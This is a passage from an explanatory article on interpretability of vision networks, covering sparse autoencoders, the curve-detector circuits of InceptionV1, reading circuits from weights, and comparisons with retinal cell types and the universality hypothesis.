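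A made-up case with two neurons and three features shows how superposition can work. Suppose the features A, B and C correspond to the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. An image that contains only A sets the two neurons to (1, 0). To read out a feature, a later layer multiplies these values by the feature's direction, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero. This correctly gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C. An image that contains both B and C sets the neurons to (−1, 0), and the readout gives 0.5 for each, half the correct strength. This kind of storage therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. The first neuron's value changes with all three features, so the neuron looks polysemantic even though each feature has a definite direction.

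### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, the task is to find the directions without knowing them in advance. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that someone trains on the activations of a larger one. It rewrites the list of activations x in a layer as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the layer, and together they form the dictionary, which usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons. The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i for this input and is never negative. The autoencoder computes it from x with a weighted sum and a rectifier. The vector b is a constant offset. In a common version, training adjusts all these quantities to minimise the loss

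L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, which grows as x̂ departs from the original activations. The second, an L1 penalty, increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, so training tends to leave most features at zero for any one input. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ correspondingly long. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for sparser descriptions.

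A newer variant, the TopK autoencoder, has no penalty and trains on the reconstruction error alone. For each input, it keeps the k largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses k instead of λ.

Both versions affect what counts as one feature. Suppose a layer has one direction for left-facing curves and another, at right angles, for right-facing curves, each of length 1. If the dictionary lists the curves separately, an image with both at strength 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single "double curve" entry pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activations but adds only √2, about 1.41. In a TopK autoencoder, the merged entry uses one of the k places instead of two. Training would tend to merge the curves if they nearly always appeared together, but the merged entry would reconstruct most images badly if they usually appeared alone. The features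 found therefore depend on what tends to occur together in the training images as well as on the network.

### From InceptionV1 to vision transformers

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues had encountered the problem of mixed units. Gorton trained the autoencoders on five early layers, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of the layer or branch studied. Each autoencoder trained on five billion activations, sampled more heavily where the network responded strongly, because most positions in an image are background and produce little activation.

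Curve detectors were the natural test because researchers already knew them better than any other units in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues had described them as a family that together covers every orientation. Gorton measured their responses to artificial curves at many angles and found gaps in that coverage. The autoencoder recovered features that closely matched the known curve neurons, as well as curve features at several of the missing angles. No single neuron corresponds to any of these new features, so the earlier neuron-by-neuron search could not have found them.

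Gorton also split several mixed neurons. One, which Olah and colleagues could not classify, separated into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex stripe-like patterns. Another, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. A third neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. It separated mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which Gorton suspected was a failure of the method. In two more autoencoders trained with a larger λ, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger. That fits the suspicion, but it also means that the strength of these features depended on the value Gorton chose for λ. Gorton called the work a very early report and presented these cases as examples, without measuring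 how common they are.

Later researchers moved to larger models and labelled features in bulk. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained TopK autoencoders on the layers of three vision transformers, each trained in a different way. They first tested whether features are easier to interpret than neurons. Raters saw 640 sets of images per layer and marked each set as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing whether it came from a feature or a neuron. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features well above neurons in every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

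Kim and colleagues then labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer. Early layers mostly had features for colours, lines and small patterns, and later ones had features for objects and their parts, including one that responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. Some early features reflected the way a transformer divides an image into patches. One detected L-shaped corners that fit neatly within the patch grid, but not the same corners when they straddled several patches.

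This is a much fuller inventory than anyone had for InceptionV1 in 2024. But Kim and colleagues found no agreed values for the number of features or for k, so they tried many settings and chose autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. A low reconstruction error shows that the dictionary describes the activations well, though other dictionaries with different entries might describe them equally well.

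### Whether a second dictionary contains the same features

Training an autoencoder starts from random values, set by a number called the seed. If features are real parts of the network, a second run on the same network and data with a new seed should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one part of the model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three models, at several layers and with several autoencoder designs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

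The classification of retinal ganglion cells would look unreliable if 70 per cent of the types disappeared whenever a new laboratory repeated the sorting. However, the 30 per cent figure comes from one language model and may not hold for vision networks. It also depends on the method, since autoencoders with the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. If this also holds for vision networks, Kim and colleagues used the less reproducible kind.

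The figure also counts every feature equally, regardless of its importance to the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the input. Two dictionaries can therefore differ in most of their features and still share the ones that carry most of this information.

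The individual unstable features changed from run to run, but they were not just noise, because they tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional regions of activation space. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same plane with different axes, one using north and east and the other using north-east and north-west. Where this happens in a network, the reproducible part is the region, and the question of which features inside it are the true ones may have no answer. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled distinct features from several runs and obtained more stable autoencoders that explained as much variance as before. A shared dictionary built this way could be a better starting point for a field than one from any single run.

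*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. An autoencoder chosen for its low error, as in Kim and colleagues' study, could therefore still contain many features that another training run would not find.

Dictionaries of different sizes also cannot match one to one. If one has twice as many entries as another, at most half of its entries can have their own partner in the smaller one, however good the training. Some mismatch is harmless if the extra entries divide broader ones, as Gorton's two boundary features divide one neuron. Retina researchers also split types when they get more data. But when they split the gene atlas's direction-selective cells into two groups, physiologists could confirm that the groups preferred different directions. Someone who enlarges a dictionary needs a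 comparable reason to call the finer division better, and the loss function does not provide one.

### Looking for the equivalent of a mosaic

The regular spacing of cells in a retinal mosaic is informative because the cells could have lain anywhere. The most literal equivalent in a convolutional network is useless, because every filter is applied across the image in a perfectly regular grid by design. A filter with no recognisable meaning is spaced just as evenly as a curve detector.

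Even in the brain, researchers cannot always test a proposed cell type by checking whether its neurons keep apart from each other. *Functional cell types in the mouse superior colliculus* describes a brain area that receives signals directly from the retina. The neurons there fall into types by their responses, but neurons of the same type do not avoid each other, and a neuron's nearest neighbour is often of its own type. Scientists can still propose types in this area, but they have to test them in other ways.

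Families of features come closer to retinal cell types. When Olah and colleagues gradually rotated images that excited one curve detector, its response faded and the next detector in the family began to respond, until the family had covered every orientation. Kim and colleagues found a similar family in the second layer of a vision transformer, along with a set of position features that together cover every patch of the image. Nobody built these arrangements into the networks by hand, although a transformer is given each patch's position. Researchers can measure the arrangements with drawn curves or average activations, so the result doesn't depend on someone's impression of what a set of photographs has in common.

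Coverage can also reveal omissions, as when gaps in the curve family suggested that there were more detectors and Gorton found some of them. But coverage doesn't determine how many members a family should have. Eight curve detectors with broad tuning could cover the circle, and so could sixteen with narrower tuning. In the retina, Meister notes that, to a good approximation, each point has just one cell of a given type, which is why excess density in group 2aw was suspicious. No one has established a comparable rule for curve detectors, so an extra one between two others could be a missing member of the family or a by-product of the autoencoder's settings. The test also needs a property that varies smoothly, such as angle or position, and there is no obvious one for a detector of animal foreheads.

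Automated scores cover far more units but answer a different question. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, started from a test for people. A participant sees one set of images that strongly excite a unit, E⁺, and one set that excite it least, E⁻. The participant then has to decide which of two new images, q⁺ and q⁻, excites the unit more. The automated version replaces the participant with a program that measures how similar two images look. If s(q, E) is the average similarity of image q to the images in set E, the estimated chance of a correct choice is

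p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and α sets the program's confidence. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

Across the 767 units people had already rated, the automated and human interpretability scores had a correlation of 0.80. Because the human ratings are noisy, even a perfect automated score could only reach a correlation of about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also predicted which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest to interpret, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Having people rate that many would have cost over a billion dollars. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use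 neurons as the parts of a shared model.

The score reduces human labour but still depends on human judgement. Zimmermann and colleagues set α using human ratings, chose a similarity measure that matches human perception, and validated the result against people. A high score means a person could probably recognise which images excite a unit. It doesn't establish that the unit is one part rather than half of one or two combined. The unit for cats and cars could score fairly well, since a new picture of a cat would resemble some of the images in E⁺ and perhaps none in E⁻. The test also uses only the most extreme images, so it can miss how a unit behaves when it is moderately active.

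Checking whether features are stable across seeds requires no human labels, and it is the closest available equivalent to checking whether two laboratories would find the same part. But every run minimises the same loss, so if merging two curves that often appear together lowers that loss, every run may merge them, and the merged feature will look stable. A ganglion cell's position is a better check on its type because it is a separate fact from the cell's response to light.

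Vision researchers have that more independent kind of evidence for a few features. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 detect curves. Four are based on how the units respond to generated images, photographs, drawn curves and rotated images. The other three are based on the weights that feed the detectors, the later units that use them, and a replacement with hand-set weights that behaves much like the originals. This resembles the agreement between response, shape and genes in ganglion cells, because a unit's inputs and uses could have contradicted the evidence from the images that excite it. Most of the labels that Kim and colleagues gave to 6,600 features are based on the images that excite those features.

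## Reading a circuit from the weights

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are probably the closest thing vision networks have to a worked-out retinal circuit. In 2020 and 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI traced the connections that produce them, tested the explanation in several ways and rebuilt the circuit by hand. InceptionV1 was already old by then, and the work itself is no longer current, but *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) still uses it as a representative example of how to explain a network by its mechanism.

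### From edges to curves

The best-studied detectors are ten units in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves that have a radius of around 60 pixels and face in a particular direction. The ten preferred directions span the circle but leave some gaps, and Gorton later found features that fill them. The units respond more strongly if the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and slightly more strongly if short lines meet it at right angles. The researchers suggested several explanations for the response to short lines but didn't favour any of them.

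*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces the chain of units that leads to these curve detectors. The chain begins with Gabor filters, which respond to a short edge or stripe at one angle. The next layers combine these into rough line detectors, and then into proper line detectors and early curve detectors. The curve detectors in mixed3b combine those lines and early curves.

The last step is the easiest to read. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when the two units prefer the same direction, the positive weights form an arc shaped like the curve the later unit detects. The later unit therefore responds when short pieces of curve lie end to end along that arc. When the two units prefer slightly different directions, the weights are often stronger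 at the end of the arc where the units agree better. When they prefer opposite directions, the weights along the arc are negative.

The negative weights probably cancel the earlier units' weak response to curves that face the wrong way. As a made-up example, suppose the arc covers three positions, and at each one the later unit has a weight of +1 from the matching early detector and −1 from the opposed one. Each early detector responds at 1 to its own curve and at 0.2 to the opposite curve. A matching curve then gives 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. An opposite curve gives 0.6 − 3 = −2.4, which the rectifier turns into 0. Without the inhibition, the later unit would respond to the opposite curve at 0.6, but the real units in mixed3b show no such response.

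*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) returns to one of the ten units, number 379, and confirms that curves in one direction excite it and curves in the opposite direction inhibit it. It also describes photographs that do both at once. Some are easy to explain because they contain two curves in different places. In others, the excitation and inhibition come from the same region, and it is harder to see what the unit is responding to. An output near zero can therefore mean that a patch is blank or that two strong inputs have cancelled out.

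The grids simplify the network a little. InceptionV1 makes this connection in two steps. It first combines many maps into a few, then applies the five-by-five filter. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores a rectifier between the steps.

### The same rule at every position

The response of a later unit b at position x is

C_b(x) = max(0, β_b + Σₐ Σₓ′ w_ba(x′ − x) Eₐ(x′))

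Eₐ(x′) is the output of early unit a at position x′, which has already passed through a rectifier, and β_b is a constant. The retinal equation has almost the same form:

Gⱼ(x, t) = Σᵢ Σₓ′ wⱼᵢ(x′ − x) Nⱼᵢ(Bᵢ(x′, t))

The network does not model time, and its units can excite some targets and inhibit others, whereas bipolar cells only excite ganglion cells. A larger difference is that physiologists had to discover the retina's equation, parts of which are still disputed. The network's equation is written in its program, so Olah and colleagues only had to explain the pattern in w.

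In both equations, the weight depends on the offset x′ − x, not on absolute position. This is exact in InceptionV1 because of convolution, but only approximate in the retina. A network that instead connects every unit to every pixel learns separate copies of the same Gabor filters at different positions. Convolution makes those copies unnecessary by applying the same filter at every position.

Vision transformers have no such rule built in. The output of an attention layer is

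Σ_h Aʰ X Wʰ

where each row of X is the vector for one patch, and h numbers the parallel attention operations, called heads. Wʰ is a fixed matrix that determines what information a head passes on. Aʰ contains the attention proportions, which change with every image. The connection between two patches is therefore Aʰ(x, x′)Wʰ, which nobody can write down as a fixed function of x′ − x. The network also receives each patch's position, so it can treat the same pattern differently in different places. Training may still lead it to a rule that hardly depends on position, but the design does not guarantee one.

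### Nearly the same rule at every angle

InceptionV1 has another regularity that nobody built in. If two curve detectors prefer directions 90 degrees apart, one's grids of weights look like the other's turned by 90 degrees. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance. A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), where g is a transformation such as a rotation. For the curve detectors, this means that rotating the image shifts the activity from each detector to the next.

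In the weights, the symmetry takes the form

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b))

where T replaces each unit with its rotated counterpart, and the grid of weights turns along with it. This shortens the description a great deal. With ten evenly spaced early detectors and ten later ones, there would be 100 grids to explain. If the symmetry held exactly, ten would be enough, and the other 90 would be rotated copies.

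The symmetry cannot be exact for ten detectors, because a square grid fits onto itself only after turns of 90 degrees, and ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart. Olah and colleagues illustrated the pattern with four detectors 90 degrees apart, chosen for their clean weights and even spacing. That is a fair way to teach the idea, but a reader who has seen only those four will expect tidier weights than the whole family has. Other families in the network are missing some rotated members.

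The researchers also trained a network with the symmetry forced on half of its units, each of which had 16 rotated copies. The network classified images very badly because they had made no effort to tune it, but it still developed curve detectors in the layer corresponding to mixed3b, along with detectors for object boundaries and for partings in fur. Olah and colleagues count this as a successful prediction. The design guaranteed rotated copies, so the informative result is that the network again learned curve detectors.

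### Seven kinds of evidence

An attractive pattern in the weights could mislead a researcher who expects to find curves. Olah and colleagues therefore assembled seven kinds of evidence:

1. **Generated images.** When the researchers adjusted an image step by step to make a unit fire more, they reliably got curves. Everything in such an image is there because it increased the response, so this is evidence about causes.
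2. **Photographs.** The photographs that excite a unit most contain curves in the expected direction. Those that excite it moderately contain flatter or slightly misaligned curves.
3. **Drawn curves.** Simple drawings with the right direction and curvature drove unit 379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect.
4. **Rotation.** As a photograph turns, one detector falls silent and the next in the family takes over.
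5. **Inputs.** The weights from earlier lines and curves amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. **Uses.** Units in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces draw on the curve detectors in the way one would expect.
7. **Replacement.** Weights that a person sets by hand produce similar detectors.

Items 2 to 4 are standard methods in visual neuroscience. Items 5 and 6 correspond to electron microscope reconstructions of the retina, except that the network's weights also give the sign and exact strength of each connection.

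The evidence is strongest for large responses, but most responses are small. Unit 379 fires at about 11 per cent of image positions, usually weakly. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded. Images with a clear or imperfect curve accounted for only about 55 per cent of the unit's average output. When the researchers traced which parts of the other images had excited the unit, they found many faint curves that the sorter had missed. These are a reasonable explanation for the remaining output, though it relies on people who already believed in curve detectors to judge what counts as a faint curve. Olah and colleagues accept that some rare second stimulus might also drive the units.

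A barely visible change in the angle or curvature of a drawn line can also shift a unit's response by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" is a good summary of a unit's behaviour, but we could not predict these shifts from it.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

For the seventh and most unusual item, Cammarata and colleagues wrote a short program to set the weights of a hand-built circuit, using the ideas they had found in InceptionV1 without copying its weights. The circuit has hundreds of units over five layers and about 50,000 parameters. When they showed both networks drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, the responses of the hand-built units approximated those of the trained units. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which approaches the work from neuroscience, also describes the hand-built circuit as reproducing the main findings from the trained one.

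A circuit built from the arcs of excitation and the opposed inhibition detects curves. It would not if these patterns were incidental, so the explanation is more than a plausible reading of the weights. Retina researchers can also build circuits in simulation, as Johnston and Lagnado did for motion anticipation, but they cannot set every synapse and compare the result with a fully known original.

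However, drawn curves are an easy test, and the hand-built units don't handle changes in colour and texture as well as the original ones do. The explanation must be missing whatever in the original weights provides that tolerance.

Small weights may matter together even if each one has little effect. Olah and colleagues say that each curve detector has a long tail of weaker connections to other features, and that they do not understand the role of many of them. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs with a weight of 1 and 1,000 with a weight of 0.05. If all the inputs are active and all the weights are positive, the large ones contribute 20 and the small ones 50. If the signs of the small weights are random, their total will typically be between -2 and 2. Finding out which case applies requires measurement, because the hand-built circuit shows only that the large pattern is enough to detect drawn curves.

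By 2021, the researchers had a compact account of one family of units in one network, which anyone with the weights could check. It is comparable to the explanation of a single type of ganglion cell, such as the direction-selective one. Meister's model covers far more, since changing its parameters accounts for many types. The work was also slow. The researchers had expected to spend about a week on the curve detectors but spent months, although they thought one could grasp the basics of most families at a glance.

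### Dog heads

The same researchers described a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. InceptionV1 learned to distinguish many breeds of dog, and it has many units for parts of dogs. Some of these units respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right. Over three layers, they form two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. A final set of units takes input from both pathways and responds to heads facing either way.

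Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this arrangement. The weights show that the network's response depends on where the parts of the dog are, although a network could recognise dogs more crudely by adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appear. For example, units for a head joined to a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. In the final step, the excitatory weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing dogs end up at the same point.

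The researchers tested part of this account by removing the unit for a right-facing head and neck. The network then misclassified animals that faced right, which is direct evidence that the unit matters for the direction they claimed. But they described this circuit much less completely than the curve detectors. They mention that parts of a head also influence the later units through more direct routes, which bypass the left and right pathways, but they left the full analysis for a later article. An angle and a radius are enough to draw a curve but not a dog's head, so systematic tests need a three-dimensional model of a dog. Anyone building a replacement by hand would also first have to explain the fur and snout detectors it starts from.

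### Smaller circuits and better parts

Later researchers tried to automate the work. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a method that removes connections and measures how well a chosen feature survives, which directly tests how much the small weights matter. It also warns that a diagram traced back to the pixels could become too large to read. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* prunes AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to find a circuit for each of its 1,000 output categories. The median circuit needed 5 per cent of the connections to keep 85 per cent of its score on a test of whether it could stand in for the full network. Even 5 per cent of AlexNet is far more than anyone could examine as closely as the curve detectors.

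Pruning does not help if individual weights are the wrong things to keep or remove. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that the 2020 work, by reading raw weights, assumed they were the network's natural parts. A weight of 0.7 could be the sum of 1.0 from one mechanism and −0.3 from another, and reading only the 0.7 would reveal neither. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examined two language models trained to have few connections. For 12 to 31 per cent of their weights, a single short description could identify when the weight matters. The share was lower in ordinary, densely connected models.

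Parameter decomposition tries to find the mechanisms directly. The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and a few should be enough to process any one input.

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) applied a related method to a vision network. For each image, they calculated how small changes to the weights would move the network's output towards or away from its output for another image. They then searched for a set of directions, each a pattern of simultaneous changes to many weights, so that a few of them could reproduce the effect for any given image. In a toy network that stored five features in two units, the method recovered one direction for each feature.

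The results were much rougher on one block of MobileNetV3-small, a compact convolutional network. Chrisman and colleagues set their method to find 100 directions, and the reconstruction error was 23 per cent. About 40 per cent of the directions were dead, meaning the method never used them. Some of the others corresponded to animal faces, colours or backgrounds, but many were hard to interpret. This falls far short of a wiring diagram of a curve detector, but the researchers used little computing power and hardly tuned the settings, so it is weak evidence about what the approach could achieve.

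*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents the most developed version, which decomposes 28 million of a language model's 67 million parameters, according to the paper's announcement. If a component is unimportant for an input, removing it along with any combination of other unimportant components should not change the output. The method therefore trains against an adversary that searches for combinations whose removal does change it. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, 320 steps of such a search could still find combinations that changed the output drastically.

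Reading a circuit from the weights is easier if researchers can redesign the network. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) studies layers that multiply two weighted sums together instead of using a rectifier, which lets researchers break the weights down with standard algebra. In one test, a small network had learned to label handwritten digits by their similarity to a hidden target image of a "1". The most important pattern in the weights captured a general solution to the task, and the rest sharpened the decision using details of the training data. This test had a known right answer to check against, which is rare, but the method does not work on networks that use rectifiers, such as InceptionV1.

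### Reading the weights of vision transformers

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) analyzed the attention weights of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They split each attention head's matrix Wʰ by singular value decomposition, which gives the directions the head reads, the direction it writes for each, and the strength of the link. Because CLIP places images and words in the same space, they could describe each direction with a few phrases without showing the network any images. One head's strongest direction matched phrases about red and pink, and another's matched phrases about winter.

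The analysis covers the last four of the model's 24 layers, well past the early stages where one would look for curves. These layers have 16 heads each and 64 directions per head, for a total of 4,096 directions. The decomposition also forces each head's directions to be at right angles to one another. If the network stores features in superposition, at other angles, a single direction may mix several features.

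Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, studied the other half of each transformer block, the small network of ordinary units. They trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a component's output from its input. Each transcoder feature reads one direction and writes others, so the weight from feature s to a later feature t is the overlap between what s writes and what t reads:

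w(s → t) = d_s · e_t

Here d_s is the sum of the directions that s writes in the layers between them, and e_t is the direction that t reads. These raw weights were misleading because two features can overlap strongly but almost never be active in the same image. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the probability that both features are active. A weight of 4 between features that are both active once in 10,000 cases becomes 0.0004, while a weight of 1 between features that are both active once in 100 cases becomes 0.01.

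To test the result, they chose 50 ImageNet categories, disabled the ten features each method ranked highest for each category, and measured how often the network still classified that category's images correctly.

| Features disabled | CLIP | DINO | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
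| Top ten by shared activity | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by both combined | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Disabling features according to the combined ranking reduced accuracy the most in all three models. Disabling random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, so differences of that size probably mean little, but the fall to 0.22 is much larger. The correction's success also means that the weights alone were not enough. Chen and colleagues had to run the network on images to find out which features are active together, and a different collection of images could give a different map.

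Kim and colleagues also used images to trace circuits in vision transformers, by estimating how much each feature affects later ones. They acknowledge that their method does not explicitly explain what attention does. Chen and colleagues' weights link features but don't show where they are in the image, and Gentile and colleagues' directions describe what an attention head passes on but not which patches that information comes from. For a curve detector in InceptionV1, by contrast, the five-by-five grid of weights shows where each input has to be.

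## Whether the same features and circuits recur

The curve-detector circuit comes from one network, InceptionV1. Training that network again from new random weights, or training a different design, is not guaranteed to produce the same circuit. Retina researchers largely assume that circuits recur across species, and they combine results from cats, monkeys and mice almost as if they had studied a single retina.

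### One retina in many animals

Meister's model assumes that all vertebrate retinas follow the same principles with different parameters. Hahn, Monavarfeshani and colleagues, including Meister, tested part of this assumption in *Evolution of neuronal cell classes and types in the vertebrate retina* (2023). They compared gene activity in retinal cells from 17 species, among them humans, mice, a chicken, a lizard, a zebrafish and a lamprey. All 17 species have the same five classes of neuron. A bipolar cell's gene activity is more similar to that of bipolar cells in other species than to that of other classes of cell in its own species.

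Types within a class vary more. The researchers sorted each species' cells into clusters, roughly one per type, and then pooled the mammals to look for groups that span species. Of 190 clusters of bipolar cells, 172 (91 per cent) belonged mainly to one of 14 shared groups. Of 408 clusters of ganglion cells, 329 (81 per cent) belonged mainly to one of 21 shared groups. A species has about 14 types of bipolar cell, give or take two, but about 29 types of ganglion cell, give or take ten. So most of the variation is in the ganglion cells, which send signals to the brain, and the earlier parts of the circuit change little.

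The shared groups depend partly on the method. At first the bipolar cells grouped by species, so Hahn and colleagues used a procedure that removes as much of the difference between species as possible. This could force unrelated types together, but two checks suggest that it mostly didn't. The 15 known types of mouse bipolar cell fell into separate groups, apart from one closely related pair, even though the procedure used no type labels. Ganglion cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment, melanopsin, also grouped together. Two of the groups held 35 clusters from 11 species, and the melanopsin gene was active in 25 of those clusters.

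The most surprising match involves midget cells, which make up more than 80 per cent of human ganglion cells. Researchers had thought that only primates have them. Hahn and colleagues matched them to the mouse's sustained alpha cells, which make up only about 2 per cent of its ganglion cells and are among the largest in its retina. Both kinds of cell give sustained responses to light, branch at corresponding depths of the inner synaptic layer and receive much of their input from corresponding types of bipolar cell. The matching procedure used none of this information. In another test, the researchers tried all of the roughly 3.6 million ways to pair four of the 45 mouse types with the macaque's two midget and two parasol types. The pairing that matched the four alpha types to their proposed counterparts came second. The ranking alone did not settle the question, because the researchers rejected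 the top match as biologically implausible.

This is what we would expect from Meister's premise. The type recurs, but its receptive field and numbers differ enormously. A modeller can express the difference in receptive fields by changing the kernels and weights.

The resemblance weakens with evolutionary distance. Birds and mammals split more than 300 million years ago, and *A cell atlas of the chick retina based on single-cell transcriptomics* reports that only a minority of chick cell types have the corresponding mammalian type as their closest relative. The lamprey's ancestors split from those of other vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. In *Molecular characterization of the sea lamprey retina*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 74 cell types. Many have counterparts in other vertebrates, but the amacrine cells and some ganglion cells seem to have diversified separately.

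Hahn and colleagues grouped cells by gene activity, which does not establish how the cells are wired. They relied on earlier anatomical work to compare the inputs of midget, parasol and alpha cells. Vertebrate retinas are also alike partly because vertebrates inherited the basic plan from a common ancestor. Two networks trained from separate random weights have no such ancestor, so if they end up with the same features, the cause must be something they share, such as their images, task, design or training method.

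### Three claims in one hypothesis

Olah and colleagues proposed that different models, trained on different tasks, form analogous features and circuits, a hypothesis they called universality. If it is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues thought that research on circuits could continue in that case. But there could be no standard model of vision networks, because there would be no common object for it to describe.

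People who say that two networks have learned the same thing may mean that their overall representations are similar, their individual features match, or their wiring matches. Researchers need a different measurement for each claim.

To compare overall representations, they can use representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They show the same images to both networks and calculate, for each network, how far apart its activations are for every pair of images:

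D(i, j) = ‖a(i) − a(j)‖

Here a(i) is the list of activations for image i. The score is the correlation between the two networks' distances across all pairs. It is high if both networks treat the same images as alike. As a made-up example, take two networks with two neurons each and three images:

| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0.71) |
| Fur | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) |
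| Blank wall | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0) |

In both networks, the curve and the fur are 1.41 apart and each is 1 away from the blank wall, so the score is perfect. But network A has one neuron for curves and another for fur, while B's second neuron responds equally to both. B still has directions for curves and fur, but they don't line up with its individual neurons. Real networks rarely get a perfect score, and one could lack a feature without lowering the score much if that feature affects only a few of the distances.

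To match individual features, researchers correlate the activity of one unit u in the first network with that of one unit v in the second:

sim(u, v) = (1/N) Σ [(m_u − μ_u)/σ_u] · [(m_v − μ_v)/σ_v]

The sum runs over N combinations of image and position. Here m_u and m_v are the activities of the two units, μ_u and μ_v are their averages, and σ_u and σ_v are their standard deviations. Olah and colleagues pointed out the main weakness of this measure, which is that different features can correlate strongly. For example, a detector of fur texture would correlate with a detector of dog bodies because dogs have fur.

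Comparing the wiring of two networks requires features that already match. Suppose early unit a and later unit b in one convolutional network correspond to a′ and b′ in another. A simple measure of how similar their wiring is would be the correlation between the grid of weights from a to b and the grid from a′ to b′. Olah and colleagues described running this kind of test across several layers and models as the way to establish that circuits recur.

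Two networks can have matching activity but different wiring. Suppose that in both networks, two early units always have the same activity as each other on the test images, say 3. In one network, a later unit gives the first early unit a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0. In the other network, it gives both a weight of 1. The later unit's output is 6 in both networks, so every unit has a perfect partner and all the distances agree. But if a new image sets the early units to 3 and 0, the outputs are 6 and 3, so an account of the first network's circuit would mispredict the second network's output.

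In 2020, Olah and colleagues had evidence of matching features across networks, but not of matching circuits. They showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (explained below) in four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and did not know whether most features recur in this way.

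### Searching for matching neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched eight vision models for units that respond alike. Three of the models generate images, and the other five analyse them and were trained on category labels, captions or unlabelled images. The researchers used a generator to make 1,600 images, ran these through the other networks and computed the correlation between every pair of units. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches, which removes many chance matches. They then merged units that duplicated one another.

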